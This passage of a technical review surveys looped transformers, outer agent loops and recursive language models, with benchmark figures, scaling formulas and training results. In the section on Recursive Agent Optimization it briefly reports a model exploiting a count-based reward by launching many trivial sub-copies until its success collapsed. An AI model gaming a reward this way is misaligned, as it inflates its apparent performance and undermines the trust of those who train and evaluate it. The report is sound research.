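Programmers have been adding another loop outside the agent loop. Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, describes the pattern from his own work with coding agents. A task goes into a queue, an agent attempts it and reports that it is done, and the harness accepts or rejects the report. After a rejection, the harness may add a message to the same session, start a new session with a different context, or pass the task to another machine. Ronacher quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that he no longer prompts Claude himself and that his job "is to write loops."

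Such a loop moves the decision to stop, another part of native agency, from the model to the software. Ronacher found that this worked very well for translating programs into another language, speed experiments, and security scans. The old program provides a standard for the translated one, and a speed test gives a number after every attempt. Much of the other output only has to last long enough for someone to learn from it.

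He has had little success with code that he wants to keep. The models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local safeguard, even when it would be better to change the design so that the failure can't occur. Each round adds another safeguard, so the program looks more robust but becomes harder to understand. He thinks long unsupervised runs in mid-2026 produced worse code than the closely supervised work of the previous autumn. This is one programmer's judgement, and he still expects the practice to spread.

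Ronacher also notes that the signal for another round need not be objective, and that many of these loops use a second language model as the judge. A judge that runs the program or measures its speed adds new information. If it only reads the code and gives an opinion, the outer loop is another form of revision without feedback and can keep repeating the same mistake.

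## Do more iterations inside the network do more work?

A loop inside the network brings in no new information, so its value depends on how much further each repetition takes the computation. Researchers measure this by comparing a looped model with an unlooped one that has either the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation, or by running a trained looped model for more loops than it had in training. The results differ so much between these measurements that a claim that looping works means little unless it specifies which one was used.

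The looped model Parcae beats an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters but loses to one that uses the same computation. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained models that run the middle third of their layers eight times. Their model with 770 million parameters scored 25.07 on Core, a combined score from many language tests. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 22.42, and one with 1.3 billion parameters scored 25.45. Running the middle third eight times and the rest once takes 10/3 as much computation as a single pass, so the looped model does about as much work per token as an ordinary model with 2.6 billion parameters. That is twice the work of the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, for a slightly lower score. During training the looped model does only about 1.4 times as much work per token, because backpropagation covers only half the loops.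 The looped model is therefore useful when memory is limited, but the larger transformer is the better choice when the main concern is the cost of computation.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accounting to earlier models. By its count, Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, should compete with an ordinary model of 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The Huginn figure assumes that the whole model repeats, but only its core does, so the estimate of about 50 billion from Huginn's developers is closer.

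### Loopie: equal training time

Gao and colleagues then tried to win the harder comparison. Their largest model, Loopie, is a mixture of experts, a network that stores many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 20 billion parameters, with 2 billion active at a time. Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, whereas Ouro runs its whole stack and then starts again from the bottom. In a smaller version of Loopie, repeating each layer did slightly worse at first than the usual method of repeating the whole stack, but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

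The baseline was a model of the Qwen3 design with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, in 48 layers with vectors of 2,048 numbers. If *L* is the number of stored layers, *D* the width of the vectors and *R* the loop count, the work per token is roughly proportional to

*L* × *D*² × *R*.

Storing 24 layers and running each twice leaves this product unchanged. But it halves the main part of the memory that training needs for intermediate results, because the software keeps one set per stored layer and recomputes the rest. Each processor can then handle twice as many texts at once, which saves time by using the processor more efficiently. Gao and colleagues used the saved time for a bigger model, with 27 layers and a width of 2,304. Its nominal work is (27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²), or 1.42 times the baseline's, yet a training step takes about the same time.

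Both models were trained on 800 billion tokens and compared by their average score on eight tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. Loopie was behind at first, caught up after about 600 billion tokens and then stayed ahead. In four smaller comparisons, with baselines of 0.15 to 1 billion active parameters, the looped model did better every time.

This is good evidence of an advantage at equal training time, which matters to developers who rent processors by the hour. Gao and colleagues also searched for the fastest settings for both models, so the comparison was fair to the baseline. But Loopie carried out 42 per cent more operations, so the result doesn't show that repeating a layer improves a model more per operation than adding a new one. The advantage might also shrink on processors with more spare memory. Loopie's later reasoning scores don't show greater efficiency per operation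 either, because they follow training on another two trillion tokens of instructions, mathematics, code and tool use, and then reinforcement learning.

When the team compared adding loops with adding stored layers, the benefit of each further loop fell quickly, and two loops gave the best trade-off. Huginn averaged 32 loops and Ouro used four, so the largest of the three models uses the fewest loops.

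### Loops or more text

In a different equal-compute test, Prairie and colleagues fixed the number of parameters and the training compute, and asked whether that compute was better used on more loops or more text. For each compute budget, the table compares the best loop count with a single pass through the same layers. A single pass uses less compute per token, so that model can train on more tokens.

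| Parameters | Training budget (10¹⁸ operations) | Best loop count | Core score, looped | Core score, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140 million | 2 | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 140 million | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140 million | 8 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140 million | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140 million | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370 million | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
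| 370 million | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370 million | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Looping does better than a single pass at the largest training budgets and mostly does worse at the small ones. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the single-pass model in the sixth row was trained on about 76 billion tokens. That is more than 500 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb recommends 20. By that point, a model that small has learned most of what it can from more text, and a developer who could use a larger model would have done so much earlier. The experiment therefore shows that loops are a good use of computation when a constraint such as a phone's memory or a shortage of text rules out a larger model.

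Within that setting, the best loop count grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens to the power 0.78. Ten times the computation thus calls for about 2.5 times the loops and six times the text. (The product exceeds ten because only part of the model loops.) To predict the loss, Prairie and colleagues fitted the formula

*L*(μ, *D*) = *E* + *X* · *N*(μ)^−*x* + *Y* · *D*^−*y*,

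where μ is the average loop count in training, *N*(μ) is the number of parameters the model would have if every repeated layer were separate, *D* here stands for the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted the loss of models outside the fit to within 1.3 per cent. It treats a loop as a kind of extra parameter, with the diminishing returns that extra parameters also have. The tests covered only two small sizes.

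With better designs, repeated layers may substitute for more parameters. The *Loopback Transformer* (2026) stores 8 layers and executes 20, while an ordinary 20-layer model has two and a half times as many parameters in its layers. After less than four billion tokens of training, the two roughly tied. The looped model scored 33.83 per cent on HellaSwag against 33.26 for the ordinary model, and 51.14 against 51.70 on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. At 374 million parameters, a looped model of this design had a lower validation loss (prediction error on text kept out of training) than an ordinary 24-layer model.

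### Combining facts that never met in training

With equal computation, looped models outperform ordinary transformers on questions that require using one stored fact to look up another. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", an ordinary transformer has to identify John Lennon and then recall whom he married. If training has stored the fact about his marriage only in the lower layers, the model has already passed those layers by the time it identifies Lennon.

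In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The models learned every fact individually and practised two-step questions built from 95 per cent of them. The test used two-step questions that combined facts from the remaining 5 per cent. A four-layer model that ran its layers once failed completely. It learned to answer the questions after about 7,000 passes through the data when it ran the same layers twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran them four times. An ordinary model with eight distinct layers, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, never got a test question right, however long it trained.

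To see why, Kohli and colleagues converted the vectors after each layer into predictions. The eight-layer model found the intermediate entity for the unfamiliar questions but failed at the second step. Nothing in its training had required it to store the facts for that step in the higher layers as well.

This strengthens the conjecture from the Ouro experiments that looped models learn a lookup once and reuse it. It also helps an agent, which often has to combine things it learned separately. But a model with ordinary layers can solve the same problem by writing "John Lennon" before it looks up the spouse. For two-step questions, looping lets a model do in a single forward pass what it can already do by writing out the intermediate step.

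### Why long loops are hard to train

If each loop adds something, nine loops should beat three. In simple looped models they often do worse, because small effects accumulate when the same weights act again and again. Prairie and colleagues write one loop as

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *h*ₜ + *B* *e* + *R*(*h*ₜ, *e*),

where *h*ₜ is the state after *t* loops and *e* the processed input. The matrix *A* determines how much of the old state survives, *B* determines how strongly the input comes in, and *R* (here a function, not the loop count) covers everything the attention and the small networks do. For a rough analysis they drop *R*. If the remaining quantities are single numbers and *A* is 0.5, the state settles at 2*Be*. If *A* is 1, the state grows by *Be* in every loop and never settles. If *A* is 1.1, whatever was there at the start is 21 times as large after 32 loops. For a matrix, the corresponding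 number is the spectral radius ρ(*A*), the factor by which repeated multiplication stretches a vector in the long run, and the condition for stability is

ρ(*A*) < 1.

Models that add the input to the state have a spectral radius of exactly 1, while Huginn's learned matrix can have any spectral radius. In Prairie and colleagues' experiments, training failed in the runs that learned a spectral radius of 1 or more and succeeded in those where it stayed below 1. Parcae keeps it below 1 by using a matrix *A* whose only non-zero entries are on the diagonal. Each of these has the form exp(−Δ · exp(α)) with a positive step size Δ, so it lies between 0 and 1 whatever value of α the model learns. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates the team tried, but the unconstrained version did so only at the lowest.

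The condition ignores *R*, so it can't guarantee stability. *Loop-μP* (2026) also points out that a repeated layer pushes a vector in the same direction every time, while distinct layers push it in largely independent directions. *N* equal steps in one direction move the vector *N* step lengths, but *N* independent steps typically move it only about √*N*. Multiplying each layer's correction by 1/*N* compensates for this, and kept training stable with up to eight loops and 384 executed layers.

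The table gives results from *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each entry comes from a separately trained model with 318 million parameters and shows its average percentage score on five language tests. Guessing would give about 25.

| Design | 3 loops | 6 loops | 9 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 41.71 | 37.32 | 24.93 |
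| Input supplied again in every loop | 43.22 | 41.97 | 42.65 |
| Fully looped | 41.53 | 42.89 | 43.43 |

The plain looped model gets worse with six loops and learns nothing usable with nine. During training, its vectors kept growing and the gradients used to adjust its weights fluctuated widely. Supplying the input again prevents this collapse, as it does in Huginn. In Fu and colleagues' design, every layer can use the previous loop's result, but only as a query for its attention. The result therefore influences what the layer retrieves but isn't added directly to the vectors.

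The paper's headline gain of 14.9 per cent compares this design with the plain loop at six loops, where the plain loop was already failing. A stricter comparison is between nine loops of the fully looped design, which score 43.43, and three loops with the input supplied again, which score 43.22. Three times the computation raised the score by only a fifth of a point, although perplexity also improved slightly, from 40.46 to 39.44. With twelve loops, the fully looped design still trained stably but scored lower than with nine, so long loops need more than stability to be worthwhile.

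### What a fixed point means

A stable loop tends to reach a state that another loop leaves as it is. Such a state *h*\* is a fixed point, which means that

*h*\* = *B*(*e*, *h*\*),

where *B* now stands for the whole repeated block. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for fixed points in four trained models, mainly while the models read questions from GSM8K. They ran each model for 128 loops and measured how far the earlier states were from the last. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

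Each layer inside the block settles at its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same cycle in every loop. Blayney and colleagues also prove that a layer's attention can change only as fast as its input does, so the attention patterns become constant too. Within the cycle, the layers divide the work much as they do in an ordinary transformer, with some specialising in moving information between positions and later ones in refining the prediction. An additional loop repeats this whole sequence.

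Once the state has settled at a fixed point, further loops use computation but change nothing. The state can get close to that point in a few loops. If every loop halves the distance, 0.4 per cent of it remains after eight loops. In Huginn, the information that a simple classifier could extract from the vectors for multiple-choice questions increased over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off.

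A loop can also settle because it has solved the problem. In the path problem from A to F, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction marks every pair of points that a path joins. Once all those pairs are marked, another round adds nothing, so the table has reached a fixed point. But a model may also settle without having solved the problem. Huginn's developers stopped the loop when successive predictions barely changed. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped their models too early, while the prediction was steady but still uncertain. They got better results by also requiring a confident prediction.

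A model that doesn't settle can get worse when it runs for more loops than it was trained on. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models with loop counts averaging 8 and never above 16, and set the spectral radius by hand. With a value of 0.25, the model predicted text equally well far beyond 16 loops. At 1.0, its vectors kept growing, its division of work drifted and its predictions deteriorated. Ouro's division of work drifts in the same way beyond its trained range, which may be why its exam score slipped when it ran for more than four loops. A stable model can thus run for longer without harm, but it doesn't necessarily benefit. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

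### Past the trained loop count

For ordinary text, the benefit ends near the loop count used in training. A small Parcae model trained with an average of eight loops had a validation loss of 3.28 after one loop, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight, so the last four loops contributed a fifteenth as much as the three before them. Prairie and colleagues describe such curves by adding a term to their training formula,

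loss after *T* loops = *L*(μ, *D*) + *Z* · exp(−*z* *T*/μ),

where *Z* and *z* are fitted constants. The first term doesn't contain *T*. Running the model for longer shrinks only the second term, so the loss approaches a floor that training has fixed. And because *T* appears divided by μ, a model trained with more loops also needs more of them to get equally close to its floor.

Fu and colleagues found a sharper limit. All of their fully looped models did best at exactly the loop count used in training, and the nine-loop model did much worse with twelve loops. They trained each model with one fixed count, whereas Parcae's count varied during training.

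Results differ for tasks that repeat a single step. In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues had models follow chains of facts, starting with two steps and adding one whenever the model mastered the current length. A model that always ran eight loops in training mastered chains of up to 16 steps. It failed on longer chains when run with eight loops, but with more loops it could follow chains of up to 24. Adding loops extended the chains a model could follow only if it had trained with more than four. Among models trained on chains of up to 12 steps, those trained with six loops reached 14 steps and those trained with eight reached 19.

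The additional loops did more work here because each one could carry the chain further. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires a long chain, which would explain why the same remedy helps so little there. With more loops, the model's preference for the right answer rose to a peak and then declined, an effect known as overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the model lost their answers first. Supplying the input again in every loop did not prevent the decline. Training with a varying loop count slowed it, but even then, going beyond about 15 loops did not help with longer chains.

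This result is mixed evidence for the view that agency comes from loops in the network. A model can apply a rule for about one and a half times as many steps as it practised, going from 16 steps to 24 or from 12 to 19. An agent's task may need hundreds of dependent steps, and nothing in these experiments suggests that increasing the loop count would let a model complete that many.

### Turning an ordinary model into a looped one

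Instead of training a new model from scratch, developers can take a finished one, repeat some of its layers and train it to use the repetition. This is the closest thing to fine-tuning a model for internal iteration.

Repeating a model's layers without further training usually makes the model worse. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a layer's correction as one large step along a curve and replace it with several smaller steps. This raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. On other models and tests, the gains were closer to one point. The method needs no extra training, but it uses more computation for every token.

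With training, a very small change to the architecture can be enough. *Closing the Loop* (2026) runs all the layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base three times. When each loop received only the previous loop's output, the second and third loops predicted text slightly worse than the first, even after training. The remedy was to mix the original input back in,

*z*ₜ = *w* *e* + (1 − *w*) *h*ₜ₋₁,

where *z*ₜ is what loop *t* receives, *e* is the original token vector, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous loop's output and *w* is a single learned number that starts close to 1. The conversion took under 1 per cent of the computation of the model's original training. Afterwards the loss in the later loops was about 0.02 below that of the first, which corresponds to a perplexity about 2 per cent lower, for three times the computation per token.

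McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, rebuilt three models with about a billion parameters each. They used the first layers as a prelude and later layers as the repeated core and coda, and threw away those in between. From TinyLlama's 22 layers they kept 16, with about 73 per cent of the parameters. The training largely follows Huginn's, with backpropagation through at most the last eight loops. They estimate the training cost as

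operations = (6*N*₁ + 2*N*₂) × tokens,

where *N*₁ counts the parameters in every layer run that backpropagation covers and *N*₂ those in the remaining runs. One of their converted Llama models has two layers in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda, and averages 32 loops. *N*₁ then covers 2 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 36 layer runs and *N*₂ covers 24 × 4 = 96, so each token costs a little over four times as much as in the original 16-layer model. Starting with few loops and adding more as training went on reduced the cost without raising the loss.

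McLeish and colleagues estimate that a looped model starting from random weights would have needed at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with the one converted from trained layers. For all three models, they report that the converted version did better at mathematics than the original trained for longer with the same computation. That comparison counts only the computation used in training. In use, the Llama model just described runs 132 layers per token at 32 loops, while the original runs 16. Because the conversion removes layers, the models needed a period of ordinary text training to recover their general language ability.

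What the loops learn depends on the training signal. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, converted a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters into a looped model and trained it on the intermediate results of a task, so that it carried out one step per loop. As with Coconut, the model learned the steps from this supervision rather than discovering them unaided, but it kept using them when later training graded only the final answer. Training 6 million added parameters gave about the same overall accuracy as training 180 million (83.8 and 84.0 per cent). The model kept 70 per cent accuracy up to 18 steps, about one and a half times the depth of its training examples, which is close to the limit that Kohli and colleagues found.

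Other conversions are meant to improve broader abilities. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) reports gains in mathematics and programming from fine-tuning existing models into looped ones. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) cites another method, LoopUS, which converts pretrained models so that they refine their internal vectors in a loop.

### Continuous thoughts and puzzle solvers

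Coconut's continuous thoughts did worse than written reasoning on arithmetic. Hao and colleagues tested only GPT-2, so their results can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks in larger models.

Several papers propose looped transformers as a remedy, including *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026). In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, the model has a fixed number of slots for latent thoughts and revises all of them in parallel in every loop. After each loop except the last, it predicts the finished thoughts and adds that estimate to the slots as a starting point for the next loop. The number of sequential steps then depends on the number of loops, not the number of thoughts. The model can also revise an early thought based on a later one, which Coconut's fixed order doesn't allow. This addresses the slowness of continuous thoughts, but parallel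 revision alone doesn't make a calculation as exact as written numbers do.

Some of the most prominent results for repeated computation come from small networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and the grid problems of ARC-AGI. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, both from 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has an elaborate structure inspired by ideas about how people think. ARC Prize removed parts of it to see which ones mattered and, according to McLeish and colleagues, only the main loop was necessary for its reasoning performance. The reduced model resembles Huginn, except that it can't make use of more loops than it had in training.

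The ablation supports the idea that repetition itself accounts for much of the performance of such networks. But these puzzles suit repetition unusually well, because the whole problem is visible from the start and the solver never has to act to get more information.

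## Can a model be trained to call itself?

A long report or a large codebase may not fit into a model's context window, but the model could still handle it by splitting the text and passing the pieces to copies of itself. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) turned this idea into a general method, and a May 2026 revision added tests of deeper recursion.

A recursive language model (RLM) is an ordinary model, with unchanged layers, run in a particular harness. It works to some extent without special training, and several groups have since trained models to work this way. Their results are the most direct test of the view that training a model to iterate makes it an agent.

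### A prompt stored as a variable

The harness opens a Python session that keeps variables between runs. It stores the prompt there as a variable and adds a function that sends text to a language model and returns the reply. The root model, which controls the session, receives only some facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening characters. It writes code to search the prompt, split it or pass parts of it to the function. The session runs the code and returns the printed output, cut to a fixed length, and the root model writes more code. The loop ends when the root model submits an answer, which can be the contents of a variable.

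In simplified notation, one turn is

(σ′, *o*) = Run(σ, *c*), *H*′ = *H* ⊕ *c* ⊕ short(*o*),

where σ stands for the session's variables, *c* for the code, *o* for its printed output and *H* for the root model's context. The prompt is in σ and enters *H* only in the fragments that the code prints. If each turn adds *m* tokens and the window holds *K*, the root model has about *K*/*m* turns. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens a turn, that makes 54 turns. But a single turn can contain a loop that calls the function thousands of times.

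Summarising also makes room for long inputs, but each summary drops details before it is clear which ones will matter. In another common design, an agent has a tool that calls a subagent, a copy of the model with an empty context. The agent has to write out every subtask in words, whereas three lines of code in an RLM session can generate ten thousand subtasks. The subagent's replies also go into the agent's context, and the agent has to write its final answer token by token. An RLM can keep the replies in variables and return an answer longer than the model could write.

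### A record of a million tokens

Suppose a record contains 25,000 quiz questions of about 40 tokens each, and someone wants to know how many ask for a place. No keyword identifies these questions, so a model has to read and label every one. The root model could print the first few lines, see that each line holds one question, send the lines in batches to the smaller model GPT-5-mini, and count the labels in code.

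Zhang and colleagues use a price of 25 cents per million tokens read by GPT-5-mini. If every call repeats 100 tokens of instructions, the batch size has the following effect.

| Questions per call | Calls | Tokens read | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 8 | 1.0 million | $0.25 |
| 250 | 100 | 1.0 million | $0.25 |
| 1 | 25,000 | 3.5 million | $0.88 |

The job would take only eight calls with pieces of about 500,000 characters, the largest that the RLM's standard instructions suggest, but models make more mistakes when they label thousands of items at once. Batches of 250 items are a reasonable compromise. If a label takes five tokens and written tokens cost eight times as much as read ones, the labels add another 25 cents. The total is about 50 cents, plus the cost of the root model's own work.

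A direct call to GPT-5 would fail because the record is nearly four times as long as the model's context window. If the record did fit, the call would cost about a dollar, judging by the 14 cents it cost to run GPT-5 on a similar task of 131,000 tokens. GPT-5 got only 44 per cent of those tasks right.

The estimate for the RLM is too low, however. It predicts less than 7 cents for 131,000 tokens, while real runs averaged 43 cents. The models reason before they answer, and some runs repeat work. At the real runs' average cost per token, the million-token record would cost about $3.30.

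### Scores and costs on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four long-context tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about codebases of up to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require combining facts from several of 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG resembles the quiz example and requires labelling nearly every line of a 131,000-token record. OOLONG-Pairs uses 32,000-token records but requires finding every pair of users whose entries meet some condition. Its score, F1, penalises both missing and wrong pairs.

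The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost of a run in brackets where the paper reports it. The RLM used GPT-5 as the root model and GPT-5-mini for the calls. CodeAct is an agent that acts by writing code, and OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
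| Agent that summarises | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with model calls, prompt in context | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without model calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM with model calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

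Much of the improvement came from keeping the prompt outside the context. The RLM scored 88.0 on BrowseComp-Plus without calling another model, and the prompts there were too long for GPT-5 alone. On the two tasks that mostly require finding the right passage, OpenCode did slightly better than the full RLM when it had the prompt in a file.

The calls mattered more on tasks that required interpreting every line. On OOLONG, the version without calls scored below GPT-5 alone, because code alone can't determine what a question is about. Adding calls raised its score by 20 points. The full RLM's 12-point lead over GPT-5 alone could be chance, since OOLONG has only 50 tasks and the lead amounts to about six of them. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 tasks. The open model Qwen3-Coder benefited less from the calls. They raised its OOLONG score from 43.5 to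 48.0 and its OOLONG-Pairs score from 17.3 to 23.1, but lowered its CodeQA score from 66.0 to 56.0.

Costs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of $0.85 on OOLONG, about twice the average, and $1.22 on BrowseComp-Plus. The median RLM run cost less than the median direct call to GPT-5, but a minority of very long runs raised the average.

### How untrained models use the session

In one recorded failure on OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder labelled the entries in batches, found 131 users who met the condition, generated all 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs in code, and stored them in a variable. It then checked the list, started again from the beginning, and repeated the labelling several times. When the harness prompted it for an answer, it wrote a different one instead of returning the stored list, and that answer was wrong.

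Prime Intellect's *Recursive Language Models* (2026) reports similar problems from January. The company, which develops open models and training software, gave GPT-5-mini the same tasks with and without an RLM harness. Its harness can make calls in parallel and gives tools such as web search only to the models the root model calls, to keep long web pages out of the root model's context.

The harness improved GPT-5-mini's results on long documents but lowered them on mathematics problems, even though the model had the same Python libraries and could have worked as before. Prime Intellect takes this as a sign that the model had adapted to the usual Python tool in training. On research questions, the RLM did worse than the ordinary set-up until the prompt explained how to split a question and delegate the parts. But the same advice hurt GLM 4.6, whose score on these questions had nearly doubled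 with the RLM harness alone. After the advice was added, GLM 4.6 nearly stopped making calls, though the advice told it to make more, and its score fell to little more than half that of the ordinary set-up.

Detailed instructions for breaking up problems helped GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many interdependent parts. Zhang and colleagues report that without the instructions, the RLM raised the model's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. With the instructions, the overall score rose to 65.6 and the mathematics score to 32.0. In that test, people supplied the knowledge of when and how to delegate. Prime Intellect predicted that models would learn this through reinforcement learning.

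### Imitating a larger model

Zhang and colleagues had already tried a simpler kind of training. They ran Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, as an RLM on 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a collection of long-context problems, and recorded 2,250 attempts. They discarded attempts that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072. Each turn by the root model became a separate training example. They also used a program to correct common mistakes, because the model had misused the command for submitting an answer in 16 per cent of turns and the command for returning a variable in 13 per cent.

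They then fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3-8B on these examples, which took 48 hours on one H100, a type of AI processor. The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, improved on the original by a median of 28.3 per cent across CodeQA, BrowseComp-Plus, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, none of which was in the training data. It also finished more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes in the session.

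The gain therefore carried over to new tasks, though all of them involved long inputs and the same harness. The percentage is relative to the original score, so a score of 20 would rise to about 26. The training covered only the root model's turns. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that answering a call is much like answering any other request, so the model mainly had to learn to manage the session. RLM-Qwen3-8B learned this by copying a larger model, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have discovered the method through its own attempts.

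### Rewarding every call

Reinforcement learning can test that, but a reward for the final result alone would hardly distinguish useful calls from useless ones. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, let every copy of the model call further copies, and trained the same weights at every level of the resulting tree. Each copy earns the reward

*R* = *s* + λ (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*,

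where *s* measures its success at its own task, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ measure the success of the *n* copies it called, and λ sets the size of the bonus. If λ is 0.4 and a successful copy calls three others, two of which succeed, it earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.27.

The bonus depends on the average because a bonus for the number of successes is easy to exploit. With that kind of bonus, ten trivial subtasks would raise the reward to 5. When Gandhi and colleagues tried rewarding the number of successes, the model launched more and more copies for easy, unnecessary work, and its success rate eventually collapsed. They left the bonus out of two of their three tests because the untrained model already delegated often enough to learn from those attempts.

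One experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on medium-difficulty tasks from TextCraft-Synth, an invented crafting game in which making one item can require making several others first. On hard tasks, the recursive version succeeded 88 per cent of the time and a version trained without delegation succeeded 20 per cent of the time, even though the whole task fitted into the non-delegating version's context window. On the hard tasks that both solved, the recursive version took nearly three times as many steps but finished two and a half times as fast, because many copies worked in parallel.

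On DeepDive, a set of research questions that require web searches, the recursive version solved 20 of 50 questions and the other version solved 12. The steps in these questions depend on one another, so the copies had to wait for each other's results, and the recursive version was 18 times slower. On the long transcripts of Oolong-Real, a 30-billion-parameter model trained in this way scored 0.320 instead of 0.203.

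Judging the subtasks is a weak point of the method. The crafting game can check whether a copy made its item, but for the other two tests Gandhi and colleagues had to ask GPT-5-mini whether a copy had completed its subtask. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write the criteria for judging its own subtasks. The paper reports average gains over earlier recursive agents of 5.38 points on TextCraft-Synth and 13.14 on another text game, and attributes them to the practice in judging. This method still uses the final result as an outside check, as SCoRe uses the answer key.

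### Why separate contexts might help

A copy with a fresh context doesn't have access to most of what has happened so far. This saves space but may also change what a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small models that have no code session. A model opens a subproblem by writing a marker, solves it in an empty context and returns only the answer. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, for example, one copy doubles 2 and returns 4, another squares 4 and returns 6, and the caller adds 1 to get 7.

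If *x* is the full record of the work and Π(*x*) is the part that belongs to the current subproblem, the two ways of choosing the next token are

chain of thought: *f*(*x*)

recursive model: *g*(Π(*x*)).

Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with a few more layers can extract Π(*x*) from the full record by itself. A model trained on chains of thought can therefore learn the same rule. In theory, it needs at most a constant factor more examples on problems like those in training. In their experiments, it caught up once it had enough data.

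But a model that sees the full record can also learn shortcuts. If an intermediate value happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the model can learn to copy that value, which stops working when the problems change. The recursive model can't learn a shortcut that depends on text outside its subproblem. The model with the full record failed on records only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

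### Transfer to longer and different tasks

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, found a similar pattern with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The model trained without a harness often earned higher rewards in training but improved less on the long versions, while the RLM did about as well on long inputs as on short ones. In three further tests, the gains carried over to tasks on a new subject that had a similar solution. For instance, training the RLM to sort questions by type helped it identify spam.

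Some of this transfer happens without self-calls. On a task that involves finding one item among near-duplicates, an agent that could only write code also handled long inputs well, because a program that solves the short version also solves the long one. The calls were important for tasks such as OOLONG, where each batch needs a model's judgement.

Transfer was weaker on eight harder benchmarks whose solutions differed from those of the training tasks. The table shows the average score, the share of runs that called another model at least once, and the share that reached the 40-turn limit.

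| Model in the RLM harness | Average score | Runs with a call | Runs at the turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B, untrained for RLM use | 15.3 | 49.5% | 35.4% |
| After reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 35.8% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B, untrained for RLM use | 46.1 | 43.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on short tasks | 48.5 | 42.4% | 25.4% |
| After reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 52.9 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
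| RLM-27B, fine-tuned on synthetic runs | 58.5 | 97.4% | 1.1% |

The older model scored 22.6 without any harness, so training only brought it back to that level. The model also learned to call itself less often and rely more on plain code. The newer model scored 30.5 without a harness and 46.1 in the RLM before being trained to use it, so models have become better at using such a session since Prime Intellect's tests.

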